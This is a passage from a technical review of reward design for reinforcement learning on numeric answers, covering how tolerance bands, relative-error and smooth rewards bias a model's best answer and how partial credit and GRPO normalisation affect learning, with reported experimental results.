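Averaging samples works only if they reflect the model's real uncertainty. *TRACT* notes that the average can still have a high error after only ordinary fine-tuning, because that training does not target numerical error. Reinforcement learning with exact match could also teach the model to answer 100 nearly every time, and the average of its samples would then be close to 100 too.

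### Relative scoring biases the answer

Suppose the model thinks the answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Absolute and squared error both favour 100. With a tolerance band of 10 either way, every answer from 60 to 140 has the same 20% chance of passing. Scores based on relative error treat large and small numbers differently, so they favour an answer away from the middle.

Take a 10% band measured on the reference. An answer $x$ passes if $|x - y| \le 0.1y$, which means that the reference must lie in the range

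$$\frac{x}{1.1} \le y \le \frac{x}{0.9}.$$

This range has length $0.202x$, so a higher answer covers more possible references until the top of the range reaches 150, at $x = 0.9 \times 150 = 135$. Above that, a higher answer covers fewer references because the bottom of the range keeps rising while no references lie above 150. The best answer is therefore 135, which passes 27.3% of the time, compared with 20.2% for an answer of 100.

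The same argument works for other relative tolerances $\varepsilon$ up to 50% and gives a best answer of $150(1 - \varepsilon)$. A 5% band favours 142.5, and a 50% band favours 75, which always passes because it is within 50% of every value from 50 to 150. With these beliefs, the best answer falls from near the top of the range to below its midpoint as the relative band widens.

Now let the reward fall in a straight line with relative error, as in $R = 1 - |x - y|/y$. The best answer minimises the expected relative error,

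$$L(x) = \frac{1}{100}\left[\int_{50}^{x} \frac{x - y}{y}\,dy + \int_{x}^{150} \frac{y - x}{y}\,dy\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{x}{50} - \ln\frac{150}{x} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \sqrt{50 \times 150} \approx 86.6.$$

The answer is low because an error of 20 is 40% of the reference when the reference is 50 but only 13% when it is 150, so being close matters more when the reference is small. Gneiting proves more generally that when the grader divides the absolute error by the reference, the best answer is the median of the possible values after each value $y$ is given a weight of $1/y$. If the grader divides by the model's answer instead, the weight is $y$ and the best answer in this example rises to 111.8, so a small change in the grader's code can reverse the direction of the bias.

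Gneiting also shows how extreme the effect can be. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, an expert who knew how the price was generated forecast its expected value each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05 and an optimist always forecast 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist's average percentage error was about 18 times smaller than the expert's. The pessimist did well because a forecast below the price can't be off by more than 100%, while the percentage error of a forecast above it has no limit. On days when the price was almost zero, even 0.05 was far too high in percentage terms, but the expert's forecast was usually much further off. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the price, the optimist had the lowest average error.

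Training rewards use this kind of score too. *STReasoner* (2026), which trains models to reason about and forecast time series, gives each forecast value a reward of 1 minus its relative error, with a minimum of 0. The minimum rules out the pessimist's strategy of answering close to zero, which then earns almost nothing. It does not remove the bias in the example above, where the best answer is still 86.6.

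The bias is much smaller when the model is only slightly unsure. If the probabilities it assigns to the true value follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the linear relative reward favours about 99, and the 10% band favours almost exactly 100. The bias matters mainly in estimation tasks where the plausible answers differ by a factor of two or more.

The effect of a relative band is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. Gneiting discusses a proposal to accept predictions of a patient's survival time if they are within a factor of two, so that a prediction of 2 months passes if the patient dies after 1 to 4 months. This band has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale, so the best prediction is the midpoint of the modal interval for the logarithm of the survival time, converted back to months. If the model's probability distribution is symmetric on that scale and has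 one peak, the best prediction is its median.

### Exact match on a continuous quantity

A length or a concentration can take any value in a range, and the probability that it exactly equals any particular value is zero. Exact match works in practice because references are rounded. If the reference and the answer both have two decimal places, an answer of 85.71 matches every true value between 85.705 and 85.715. Exact match is then a band with a half-width of 0.005, whose centre must be a multiple of 0.01. If both were rounded to the nearest ten, the half-width would be 5.

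The width of the tolerance band can change which answer is best. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) uses a distribution with a narrow hump near −2, which holds a quarter of the probability, and a broad, slightly lower hump around 2, which holds the rest. A band of ±0.1 captures about 4.1% of outcomes at the narrow hump and 4.0% at the broad one, so it favours the narrow hump. Widening the band to ±0.5 raises these shares to about 18% and 20%, so the broad hump becomes the better answer.

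Very narrow bands also make the best answer hard to find. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 values from this distribution and looked for the answer with the most values within 0.1 of it. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the winning answer was closer to the true peak than to the other peak only 447 times. A model trained on a limited number of problems could have the same difficulty, since the average rewards at the two peaks differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

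No reward can favour the true peak for every belief the model might hold, whatever the rounding, even if those beliefs always form a smooth curve with one peak. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) prove this in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*; in their terms, the mode is not elicitable.

Their proof uses pairs of curves that are almost flat over the same interval, each with a slight peak in a different place. As the peaks shrink, the curves become nearly identical, so any answer has nearly the same expected reward under both. But the reward is supposed to favour a different answer for each curve, however slight the peaks are. In the limit, this is possible only if both answers receive the same average reward over the interval. Repeating the argument for many intervals shows that the reward cannot depend on the answer at all, apart from cases with zero probability.

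The theorem does not apply to counts or rounded values, where exact match favours the mode. It also doesn't prevent training in practice, since every real grader has finite precision. But it does mean that a reward can't target "the most likely value" of a continuous quantity without specifying the width of a tolerance band. Shrinking that width towards zero doesn't remove the need for one because, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out, the reward in the limit is zero almost everywhere.

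### A smooth reward is an average of bands

Cai and colleagues treat a smooth reward as the chance of passing a band whose tolerance is drawn at random. For an error $e$ and a random tolerance $t$, the reward is $R(e) = P(t \ge e)$, which never increases with the error. Conversely, any reward that starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 corresponds to some distribution of tolerances. Cai and colleagues chose the exponential distribution partly because it requires the fewest assumptions about a positive quantity whose average is known.

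By this identity, an answer's expected smooth reward is its chance of passing, averaged over all the tolerances. Each tolerance alone would favour the midpoint of its modal interval, so the smooth reward favours a compromise between those midpoints.

In the example with four possible answers, let the reward be $\exp(-|x - y|/T)$, so that $T$ is the average tolerance. When $T$ is below about 8.5, strict tolerances dominate and the best answer is 100, as with exact match. When $T$ is between about 8.5 and 32.5, the best answer is 150, as with the band of 10. When $T$ is higher, the best answer is 140, the median, because for large $T$ the reward is close to $1 - |x - y|/T$ and ranks answers by absolute error. The choice of $T$ affects the model's answer much as the width of a band does.

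Cai and colleagues note that as $T$ grows without limit, the reward for every answer with a finite error approaches 1. The differences between rewards shrink towards zero, but the standard group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges those differences again. A very large $T$ would therefore train the model much as absolute error does, at least until the differences are so small that the computer's arithmetic rounds them away.

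Several projects score an answer against a fixed list of tolerances and average the results. *QuantiPhy* (2025), a benchmark of physical reasoning from video, uses mean relative accuracy, a measure that Yang and colleagues introduced for spatial questions. The score is the share of ten relative error bands, from 5% to 50% in steps of five percentage points, that the answer falls within. *QuantiPhy* uses this measure instead of raw relative error because it is easier to interpret and more forgiving of small measurement imperfections. *From Correspondence to Actions* (2026) uses the same kind of measure as a training reward for questions about distance and depth, and *SpatialEvo* (2026) uses eleven bands over the same range for room sizes, object sizes and distances.

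For beliefs spread evenly from 50 to 150, the ten-band average favours 97.5 and the eleven-band average favours about 95. Both are close to the middle because the narrow bands push the answer up and the wide ones push it down. The linear relative reward is also an average of bands, with the tolerance drawn evenly between 0 and 100%. Its best answer is lower, at 86.6, partly because it includes wider bands. The ten- and eleven-band averages are therefore less biased here than a single 10% band or the linear reward, but this is partly luck, and other beliefs would give different results.

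Tiered rewards are also averages of bands. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3.0 points for an exact match, 0.9 for an answer within 10% of the reference, 0.5 within 20%, and −1.5 for other wrong answers.

With the four-answer beliefs, answering 100 earns an average of 0.08 points under this scheme, answering 140 earns 0.51 and answering 150 earns 0.52. An exact match earns more than three times as much as a near miss, but the partial credit still makes the best answer different from the most likely one. *SpatialEvo* gives less partial credit when the task is to count objects, with 0.3 for an answer that is off by one and 0.1 for one that is off by two. It would therefore change the best answer only when the leading candidates are closer in probability. For example, if a model gives 36% to a count of 5, 34% to 8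 and 30% to 9, exact match favours 5 but this reward favours 8.

### As the model becomes certain

Suppose a model is 90% sure that the answer is 100, but there is a 10% chance that it made a slip and the answer is 108. Exact match favours 100. So do absolute error and the exponential reward based on it, which always favour a value that has more than half of the probability. Squared error favours 100.8. A band of 5 either way favours any answer from 103 to 105, because these are within 5 of both candidates and always pass, while 100 passes only 90% of the time. A band can therefore favour an answer that the model gives no chance of being right over one that it gives a 90% chance.

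This conflict disappears when the model can be completely certain, as a competent solver can be on a derivation task. The expected reward is then $R(x, y)$ for the one possible reference, so every reward with a unique peak at $x = y$ has the same best answer. This includes exact match, absolute error, squared error and all the smooth and tiered rewards above. The choice among them can still affect how fast the model learns.

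A flat band rewards every answer inside it equally. With a 2% band and a reference of 100, any answer from 98 to 102 earns 1, so the accuracy reward does not favour 100. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* avoids this with a reward that is 1 for the exact value and falls along a quadratic curve to 0 at a relative error of 2%. An answer of 101 then earns 0.75, less than the exact answer.

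## How does partial credit change what the model learns from each attempt?

A training step compares only the attempts the model actually makes, so if none of them earns any reward, the model learns nothing from that step, even though a correct answer would have been rewarded. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from in these cases, but it also reinforces some wrong answers.

### When every attempt fails

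Suppose the reference answer is 100 and four attempts give the answers 97, 90, 60 and 250. Under exact match, all four rewards are 0, so all four advantages are also 0 and the model doesn't learn that 250 is a worse answer than 97.

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate on the problem. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both right and wrong answers is

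$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With 16 attempts at a problem, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 81% when the model succeeds 10% of the time, 15% when it succeeds 1% of the time, and under 2% when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. The chances are the same at success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9%, but partial credit for closeness helps little there, because when all 16 attempts get the same result, they are almost certainly all right and earn full marks.

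*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an extreme example from a task without numeric answers. Under a pass/fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 attempts received any reward, although some of the failures had met about 90% of the grading criteria. The attempts came in groups of six, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups contained a reward the model could learn from. Numeric tasks have the same problem when the tolerance band is too narrow. In *MedCalc-R1* (2026), which trains models on medical calculations, the model's performance barely changed when the tolerance was 0.001.

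### What partial credit reinforces

Now let the reward be 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0. The attempts at 97, 90, 60 and 250 earn 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0. The mean is 0.6175 and the standard deviation is about 0.383, so the advantages are +0.92, +0.74, −0.05 and −1.61. The update makes the first two attempts more likely and the last one much less likely.

Partial credit also changes groups that already had a learning signal. This table shows what happens if the fourth attempt is 100 instead of 250.

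| Attempt | Partial credit | Advantage if the fourth attempt is 250 | Advantage if the fourth attempt is 100 | Exact-match advantage if the fourth attempt is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | +0.92 | +0.65 | −0.58 |
| 90 | 0.90 | +0.74 | +0.20 | −0.58 |
| 60 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −1.69 | −0.58 |
| Fourth attempt | 0 or 1 | −1.61 | +0.84 | +1.73 |

When the group includes a correct attempt, exact match discourages all three wrong answers, but partial credit reinforces two of them. The attempt that answered 97 gets more than three quarters as much reinforcement as the correct one.

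The same advantage applies to every token of an attempt, so the update reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. This is a problem if the answer was close by luck. Take the earlier puzzle about a number that leaves 75 when a quarter of it is subtracted. A common mistake is to add a quarter of 75 to 75, which gives 93.75 and earns 0.94. A solver who correctly writes that three quarters of the number is 75, but then multiplies by 4 and forgets to divide by 3, gets 300 and earns nothing.

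### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose four attempts earn 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. The standard deviation is only about 0.004, and dividing each reward's difference from the mean by it gives advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages. The standard formula therefore pushes the model from 0.98 towards 0.99 as hard as it would push it from a wrong answer to a right one.

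Binary rewards don't have this problem. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong attempt, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) notes that dividing by it therefore changes the relative scale of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. The models in that paper are trained to make recommendations, and one of the rewards is the share of respondents who named an item. With 40 respondents, the division can make a single vote count as much as a unanimous choice. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with the same reward once the developers also controlled its output length, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

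Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in reward, which does the most harm when those differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made no difference on mathematics with binary rewards. Closeness to the reference is often a noisy reward on estimation tasks. Laboratories disagree so much about a compound's solubility that when two predictions differ by 0.01 log units, chance largely determines which is closer to the recorded value. The division can turn that difference into a full-strength update.

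Dr. GRPO, the variant that subtracts the mean without dividing, keeps small differences small. The rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 then give advantages of +0.0075 and −0.0025, a hundred times smaller than those from 1 and 0. But this also reduces what the model learns from hard problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with binary rewards and the division, the update from a group is

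$$g = \sigma \, \Delta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average update directions of the right and wrong attempts. Without the division, the update is $\sigma^2 \Delta$. For the same $\Delta$, a group with one right answer out of eight counts 66% as much as an evenly split group with the division, and only 44% as much without it.

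Designers often try to limit the side effects of partial credit by making it small. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns a fifth of the credit above. In the group with 97, 90, 60 and 100, the advantages become −0.49, −0.53, −0.70 and +1.73, so training again pushes the model only towards the correct answer. But in the group with no correct answer, the advantages are still +0.92, +0.74, −0.05 and −1.61, because the division cancels the factor of a fifth. Small partial credit therefore has a weak effect only in groups that contain a correct attempt. To weaken its effect in the other groups too, designers have to leave out the division.

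### Evidence for partial credit

Jiao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Operator*, trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to estimate depths, distances and sizes in 3D scenes. Their reward for a numeric answer is

$$\tilde r = \frac{2}{1 + \exp\bigl(k\,(x - y)^2\bigr)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The parameter $k$ sets how strict the reward is. It rises from about 1 to about 100 over training along an S-shaped curve, with the fastest change halfway through. If lengths are in metres, the rewards are as follows.

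| Point in training | $k$ | Error of 0.1 m | Error of 0.5 m | Error of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| One quarter | 8.5 | 0.96 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Halfway | 50.5 | 0.75 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| End | 99.3 | 0.54 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The reward depends on the absolute error, so being off by 10 centimetres costs the same for a cup as for a room.

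They also changed the advantage. After computing the standard group-relative advantage $A_i$, they multiply it by the attempt's own smooth reward:

$$A_i' = A_i \cdot \tilde r_i.$$

Multiplying each advantage by the attempt's reward keeps the model from learning much from the best attempt in a group where every attempt is bad. For example, if four attempts earn 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first gets an advantage of 0.035 instead of 1.73. The multiplier barely affects near-ties among good attempts, so rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 still lead to large updates. It also removes most of the penalty for bad attempts. With partial credit in the earlier example of 97, 90, 60 and 250, the advantages would be +0.89, +0.66, −0.03 and 0, so training would no longer discourage the attempt at 250. Multiplying by a low reward weakens the signal from low-reward attempts, although Jiao and colleagues describe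 the change as recovering a signal from them.

They compared six versions on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.7% |
| Standard GRPO, binary reward | 54.4% |
| Standard GRPO, smooth reward with fixed $k$ | 53.8% |
| Modified advantage, smooth reward with fixed $k$ | 55.4% |
| Modified advantage, $k$ rising in a straight line | 58.9% |
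| Modified advantage, $k$ rising along the S-curve | 60.0% |

Replacing the binary reward with a smooth one on its own slightly lowered accuracy. The full method beat the binary reward by 5.6 points, of which 4.6 came from the schedule. None of these runs combines the schedule with the standard advantage, so it isn't clear whether the modified advantage is needed. A binary reward with a different band width might have done better or worse than 54.4%.

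Comparing each attempt with the rest of its group still mattered. When Jiao and colleagues used only the absolute reward, accuracy was 43.1%, lower than with supervised fine-tuning.

The evidence from mathematics comes from Jha and Kumar, whose partial credit is proportional to $1/(1+e)$, where $e$ is the relative error. Their small model has 0.5 billion parameters and learns grade-school word problems with help from a teacher model of 1.5 billion. Early in training, about 49% of its attempts were correct. Counting wrong attempts with a closeness score above 0.1 as rewarded raised the share of rewarded attempts to about 55%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 38%.)

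The rise is small given how lenient the threshold is. For references of at least 1, an answer can be off by almost nine times the reference and still score above 0.1. Only about 12% of the wrong attempts scored that high, which suggests that most of the others contained no readable number, a failure that partial credit for closeness can't help with.

Even so, removing the partial credit lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 66.3%, averaged over five runs, the largest drop from removing any one component. This is good evidence that the credit helped in this system, but the system differs from GRPO in two relevant ways. First, the small model also learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it gets a signal even when every attempt is wrong. Second, the partial credit multiplies a separate term that only ever makes an attempt more likely, without comparing it to the rest of the group.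 A near miss earns at most 0.10 in that term, while a correct answer earns between 0.30 and 0.45.

Partial credit may not need to be fine-grained. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared rewards for models doing multi-turn tasks. A continuous reward beat a binary one by 0.079 on the paper's main measure, and a version rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of that advantage. The paper attributes the gain to groups in which every attempt would have failed under the binary reward. If the same holds for numeric tasks, a simple tiered reward could provide most of the benefit of a smooth one.

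### How middling answers can stall learning

The main theoretical argument against partial credit comes from Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They prove that training can raise the probability of an answer with a middling reward and delay learning of the best answer. This happens when the middling answer's reward is above the model's current average and the model starts out much more likely to give that answer than the best one.

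One simulation has five possible outputs. The best one gets a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 5%. A middling one gets 0.8 and starts at 50%. The other three each get −1 and together start at the remaining 45%, so the average reward at the start is 0.

The model gives each output a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the simplest version of their theory, the score of output $y$ changes at the rate

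$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the middling one's rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. Probabilities must add up to 1, so an output gains probability only if its score rises faster than the average score, weighted by probability. That average rises at about 0.135 here. The best output therefore becomes less likely, even though it earns the highest reward.

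If the middling output earns −1 instead, the average reward drops to −0.9. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.095 while all the other scores fall, so its probability grows from the start.

Once the model gives the middling output nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and almost nothing pushes the model away from that output. According to the theorem, the extra delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is unlikely enough at the start. If the best output has initial probability $p$, the time to learn it is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the middling reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ without it. For a $p$ of one in a million, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3, ignoring constants, but the true gap could be larger.

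The proof also assumes that each update accounts for every possible output, however unlikely, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. If the model gives the best answer once in a million attempts, training with an all-or-nothing reward will almost never encounter it. The theorem's comparison therefore makes strict rewards look better than they would be in practice.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model had to follow two instructions about the form of its response rather than produce a number. One pair of instructions required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. The model made 96 attempts at each problem per step, far more than is usual.

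When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but it did so in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

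For some other pairs of one easy and one hard instruction, however, the model quickly learned both under half credit. The all-or-nothing reward failed in some of these cases, usually when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start.

### When each argument applies

The case for partial credit is strongest when the model almost never succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video models with a binary reward for 1,000 steps. Success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree, a harder puzzle. If a model already succeeds in a reasonable share of attempts, it can learn from a binary reward, and partial credit mainly adds the risk of reinforcing wrong answers.

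The effect of partial credit also depends on how common near misses are relative to correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and a model answers 97 in half of its attempts and 100 in 5%. With eight attempts per group, about two thirds of groups contain no correct answer, and partial credit reinforces 97 in most of them. If the model instead answers 100 as often as 97, nearly all groups contain a correct answer, which gets a larger advantage than 97.

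The last condition is whether the near miss comes from reasoning similar to that behind the correct answer. Shang and colleagues prove that a middling output does less harm when the model represents it similarly to the best one, because reinforcing one then makes the other more likely. If the two are extremely similar, rewarding the middling output may even be necessary for learning the best one. An answer of 97 from the right formula with a rounded constant would probably meet this condition. The answer of 93.75 to the puzzle above would not, because reinforcing the wrong method does little to teach the right one.

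Experiments show that other kinds of partial credit can also be worse than none. *Beyond Binary* (2026) trained models to write code and found that rewarding the raw share of tests passed did worse than rewarding only complete solutions. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared a binary reward with a five-part one on physics problems and recommends the binary reward. Its explanation is that the five-part reward ranked wrong attempts by formatting, which a model can improve without solving the physics. Rewarding numeric closeness has a similar weakness when a rough guess lands near the answer.

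The objection of Shang and colleagues applies mainly to derivation tasks, where 97 is a wrong answer that a model could get stuck on. On an estimation task, 97 may be as good an answer as anyone could give, so it would not crowd out a better one. The noise that normalisation amplifies is mainly a problem for estimation tasks.

### Tightening the reward over time

Training could start with partial credit and become strict later. Partial credit could improve the model until some of its answers meet the strict standard, and the strict reward could then keep it from settling for near misses.

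Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on programming puzzles based on a 2010 game called Manufactoria. They wrote the puzzles in a new programming language so that the model could not have seen the solutions before. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. They trained it in three ways:

- With a reward only for passing every test, it made no progress.
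- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test.
- With the share of tests passed as a warm-up, followed by the strict reward, it stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

The warm-up worked even though it left the model far from solving puzzles reliably. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts in total. Even a success rate of 0.5% gives about four complete solutions per step, enough for the strict reward to reinforce.

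The model needed partial credit to get started, but it stalled when partial credit was the only reward. The schedule does not work on every task, however. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Switching to the strict reward at that point would have left it with nothing to learn from.

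There are also ways to warm up the model without partial credit. When Sun and colleagues first trained the model on easier pattern-matching puzzles, it went on to master the original family, which also involves patterns. Equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not help. Verma's field guide recommends supervised training first, and partial credit only if the reward then stays at zero.

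Whether tightening answers Shang and colleagues' objection depends on when it happens. If training switches to exact match while the model still gives varied answers, some groups will contain a correct one. If the model already answers 97 almost every time, every attempt in most groups will earn 0 and the model will keep answering 97. Shang and colleagues cite the Manufactoria result themselves and suggest studying rewards that adapt to the problem and the stage of training. A designer could track the share of groups that contain a correct attempt and remove the partial credit once that share is high enough.

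Tightening the reward gradually, as Jiao and colleagues did, makes the timing less critical, because the reward still separates better attempts from worse ones throughout. Their results are the most direct evidence for tightening on numeric tasks, but they come from one set of experiments on estimating quantities from images, where a model can improve by refining its estimates slightly. On a derivation task, a model may have to switch to a different method, and it could stop receiving reward for near misses with the old method before it finds a better one.

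On an estimation task, the tightening also has to stop at the accuracy the information allows. If the best possible estimate is typically off by half a metre, the final reward in that schedule is less than one billionth. Multiplying the advantage by that reward leaves almost nothing to learn from, much like exact match when every attempt fails.

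## How wide should the band be, and does a smooth reward do better?

A designer who uses the same reward throughout training has to decide how lenient to make it. Too narrow a band leaves most groups without a learning signal, and too wide a band stops encouraging improvement once the model is roughly right. Few experiments change only the width, and two that do seem to contradict each other. In one, widening or narrowing the band cut the model's score by about half or more. In the other, half-widths from 0.15 to 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5 gave nearly the same results.

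### Drawing boxes around objects

The large effect comes from a task in which the model draws a box around an object in a video frame. Its answer is four numbers, the pixel coordinates of two opposite corners. The usual measure of accuracy is overlap, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't touch.

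Overlap behaves like a relative error. If the predicted box has the right size but sits too far to one side by a fraction $s$ of its width, the overlap is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}.$$

A shift of 10% gives an overlap of 0.82, and a shift of a third gives 0.5. Requiring an overlap of at least 0.5 therefore sets a tolerance band that scales with the object's size.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, images, audio and video, to draw a box around the object that a query describes. A separate program then turns the box into an outline and follows the object through the video. The boxes determined 80% of the reward, and the format of the response the other 20%. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a true box reached a threshold. The final score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the outlines match the true ones on 6,791 test cases.

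| Required overlap | Largest sideways shift that passes | Largest oversized box that passes | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% of the width | 3.3 times the true area | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 33% of the width | 2.0 times the true area | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | 18% of the width | 1.4 times the true area | 21.0 |

Ni and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.3 to oversized boxes, which the lenient threshold accepts. Their reward figures suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The run with a threshold of 0.5 ended with an average reward of 0.80. Every box that passes at 0.5 also passes at 0.3, so the same model would have averaged at least 0.80 under the lenient reward, whereas the lenient run reached only about 0.75. The lenient reward therefore scored sloppy boxes the same as accurate ones, not higher, and the model ended up with a policy that was worse even by the lenient standard.

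At 0.7, the average reward stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps, which is what a well-formatted response earns if none of its boxes pass. This fits the explanation that the model had too little to learn from, but that wouldn't explain why training at 0.7 made it much worse. A model that learns nothing should stay as good as it was, and the untrained model scored 37.9 even without the system's other stages, which choose the best frame and rewrite the query. The model may have learned from a few boxes that passed by chance, but the paper doesn't test this.

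Another comparison in the paper is a reason to distrust the exact numbers. When Ni and colleagues lowered the weight of the boxes from 80% to 60% of the reward, the score fell from 53.3 to 37.4. This weight should make no difference in a group where every attempt has the right format, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Either formatting errors were common for much of the training, or results vary a lot from run to run, and Ni and colleagues report no repeat runs. A spread of 32 points is probably too large to be noise alone, but it is not enough to conclude that 0.5 is the best threshold in general.

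*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a second test with boxes. It used the MaxRL algorithm to train one model with a threshold of 0.5 and another with a threshold of 0.75. A third model learned from the overlap itself as a continuous reward, but with a different algorithm, TailRL.

| Training reward | Test cases correct at an overlap of 0.75 | Test cases correct at an overlap of 0.9 |
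|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 30% | 2% |
| Threshold of 0.75 | about 63% | 24% |
| Continuous overlap | about 63% | about 39% |

All three models did about equally well at the most lenient test threshold. Testing only at that threshold would have hidden the fact that the model trained with the wide band almost never drew a very accurate box. Each model was accurate up to its training threshold and much less accurate beyond it. The continuous reward avoided this limit, although some of its lead at 0.9 may come from the different algorithm.

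The strict threshold did no harm here, unlike in Ni and colleagues' experiment. How hard a threshold is to meet depends on the images and on how accurate the model already is. *MedLoc-R1* (2026), which trains models to locate abnormalities in medical images, argues that even 0.5 can be too strict when lesions are small and their edges are blurred. It therefore adjusts the threshold during training as the model's performance changes.

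### Why image-quality scores were less sensitive

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Insight*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads images, to rate the quality of photographs from 1 to 5. An answer earned the reward if it was within a fixed distance of the average rating from human viewers. The researchers trained the model on about 7,000 photographs from the KonIQ dataset and tested it on other KonIQ photographs and six more datasets.

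They measure success by the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.

| Half-width of the band | Correlation on KonIQ | Average over all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.918 | 0.797 |
| 0.25 | 0.929 | 0.807 |
| 0.30 | 0.932 | 0.805 |
| 0.35 | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| 0.40 | 0.930 | 0.796 |
| 0.50 | 0.928 | 0.808 |

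The averages differ by at most 0.012 and follow no clear pattern, though the widest band scored slightly higher than the rest. Leaving out a second training task, identifying distortions such as blur and noise, had a larger effect, lowering the average from 0.806 to 0.765. Li and colleagues conclude that the width needs no careful tuning. They don't report repeat runs either, but six similar results are less likely to be due to chance than one large difference.

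The two experiments varied the width by similar factors, so the range of widths doesn't explain why they disagree. The widest band here is 3.3 times as wide as the narrowest. In Ni and colleagues' experiment, the most lenient threshold allows about three times as large a sideways shift as the strictest.

A more likely reason is that even the narrowest band was easy enough to hit. A model that picked a number between 1 and 5 at random would land within 0.15 of a mid-range score 7.5% of the time. Li and colleagues used eight attempts per photograph, so 46% of groups would contain at least one accepted answer even with random guessing. A real model should do better. A box is harder to hit by chance because all four numbers have to be roughly right.

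*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related effect when it trained a model to mark points on images. When only marks less than 10 units from the target earned a reward, the model averaged 0.23 uses of the marking tool per sample. When the reward fell linearly with distance, the average rose to 0.643. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the marks, but they suggest that a hard cutoff can lead a model to use a tool less often.

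The narrow bands in the image-quality experiment may have been wide enough, and the wide ones probably did no harm because the task is uncertain. Suppose the model's beliefs about the human score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a half-width of 0.50, an answer at the centre of the curve passes 90% of the time, and one that is 0.2 too high passes 83% of the time. With a half-width of 0.15, the figures are 38% and 31%. The central answer's pass rate is about seven percentage points higher in both cases, so both bands push the model towards the centre about equally.

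This works only while the model remains uncertain. Drawing a box is closer to a derivation task, because people can usually see where an object's edges are. A model that can reliably get within the band earns no extra reward for being closer to its centre, which fits the results from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. In general, a wide band should do little harm if the unavoidable error is about as large as the band, and more harm if the model could be much more accurate than the band requires.

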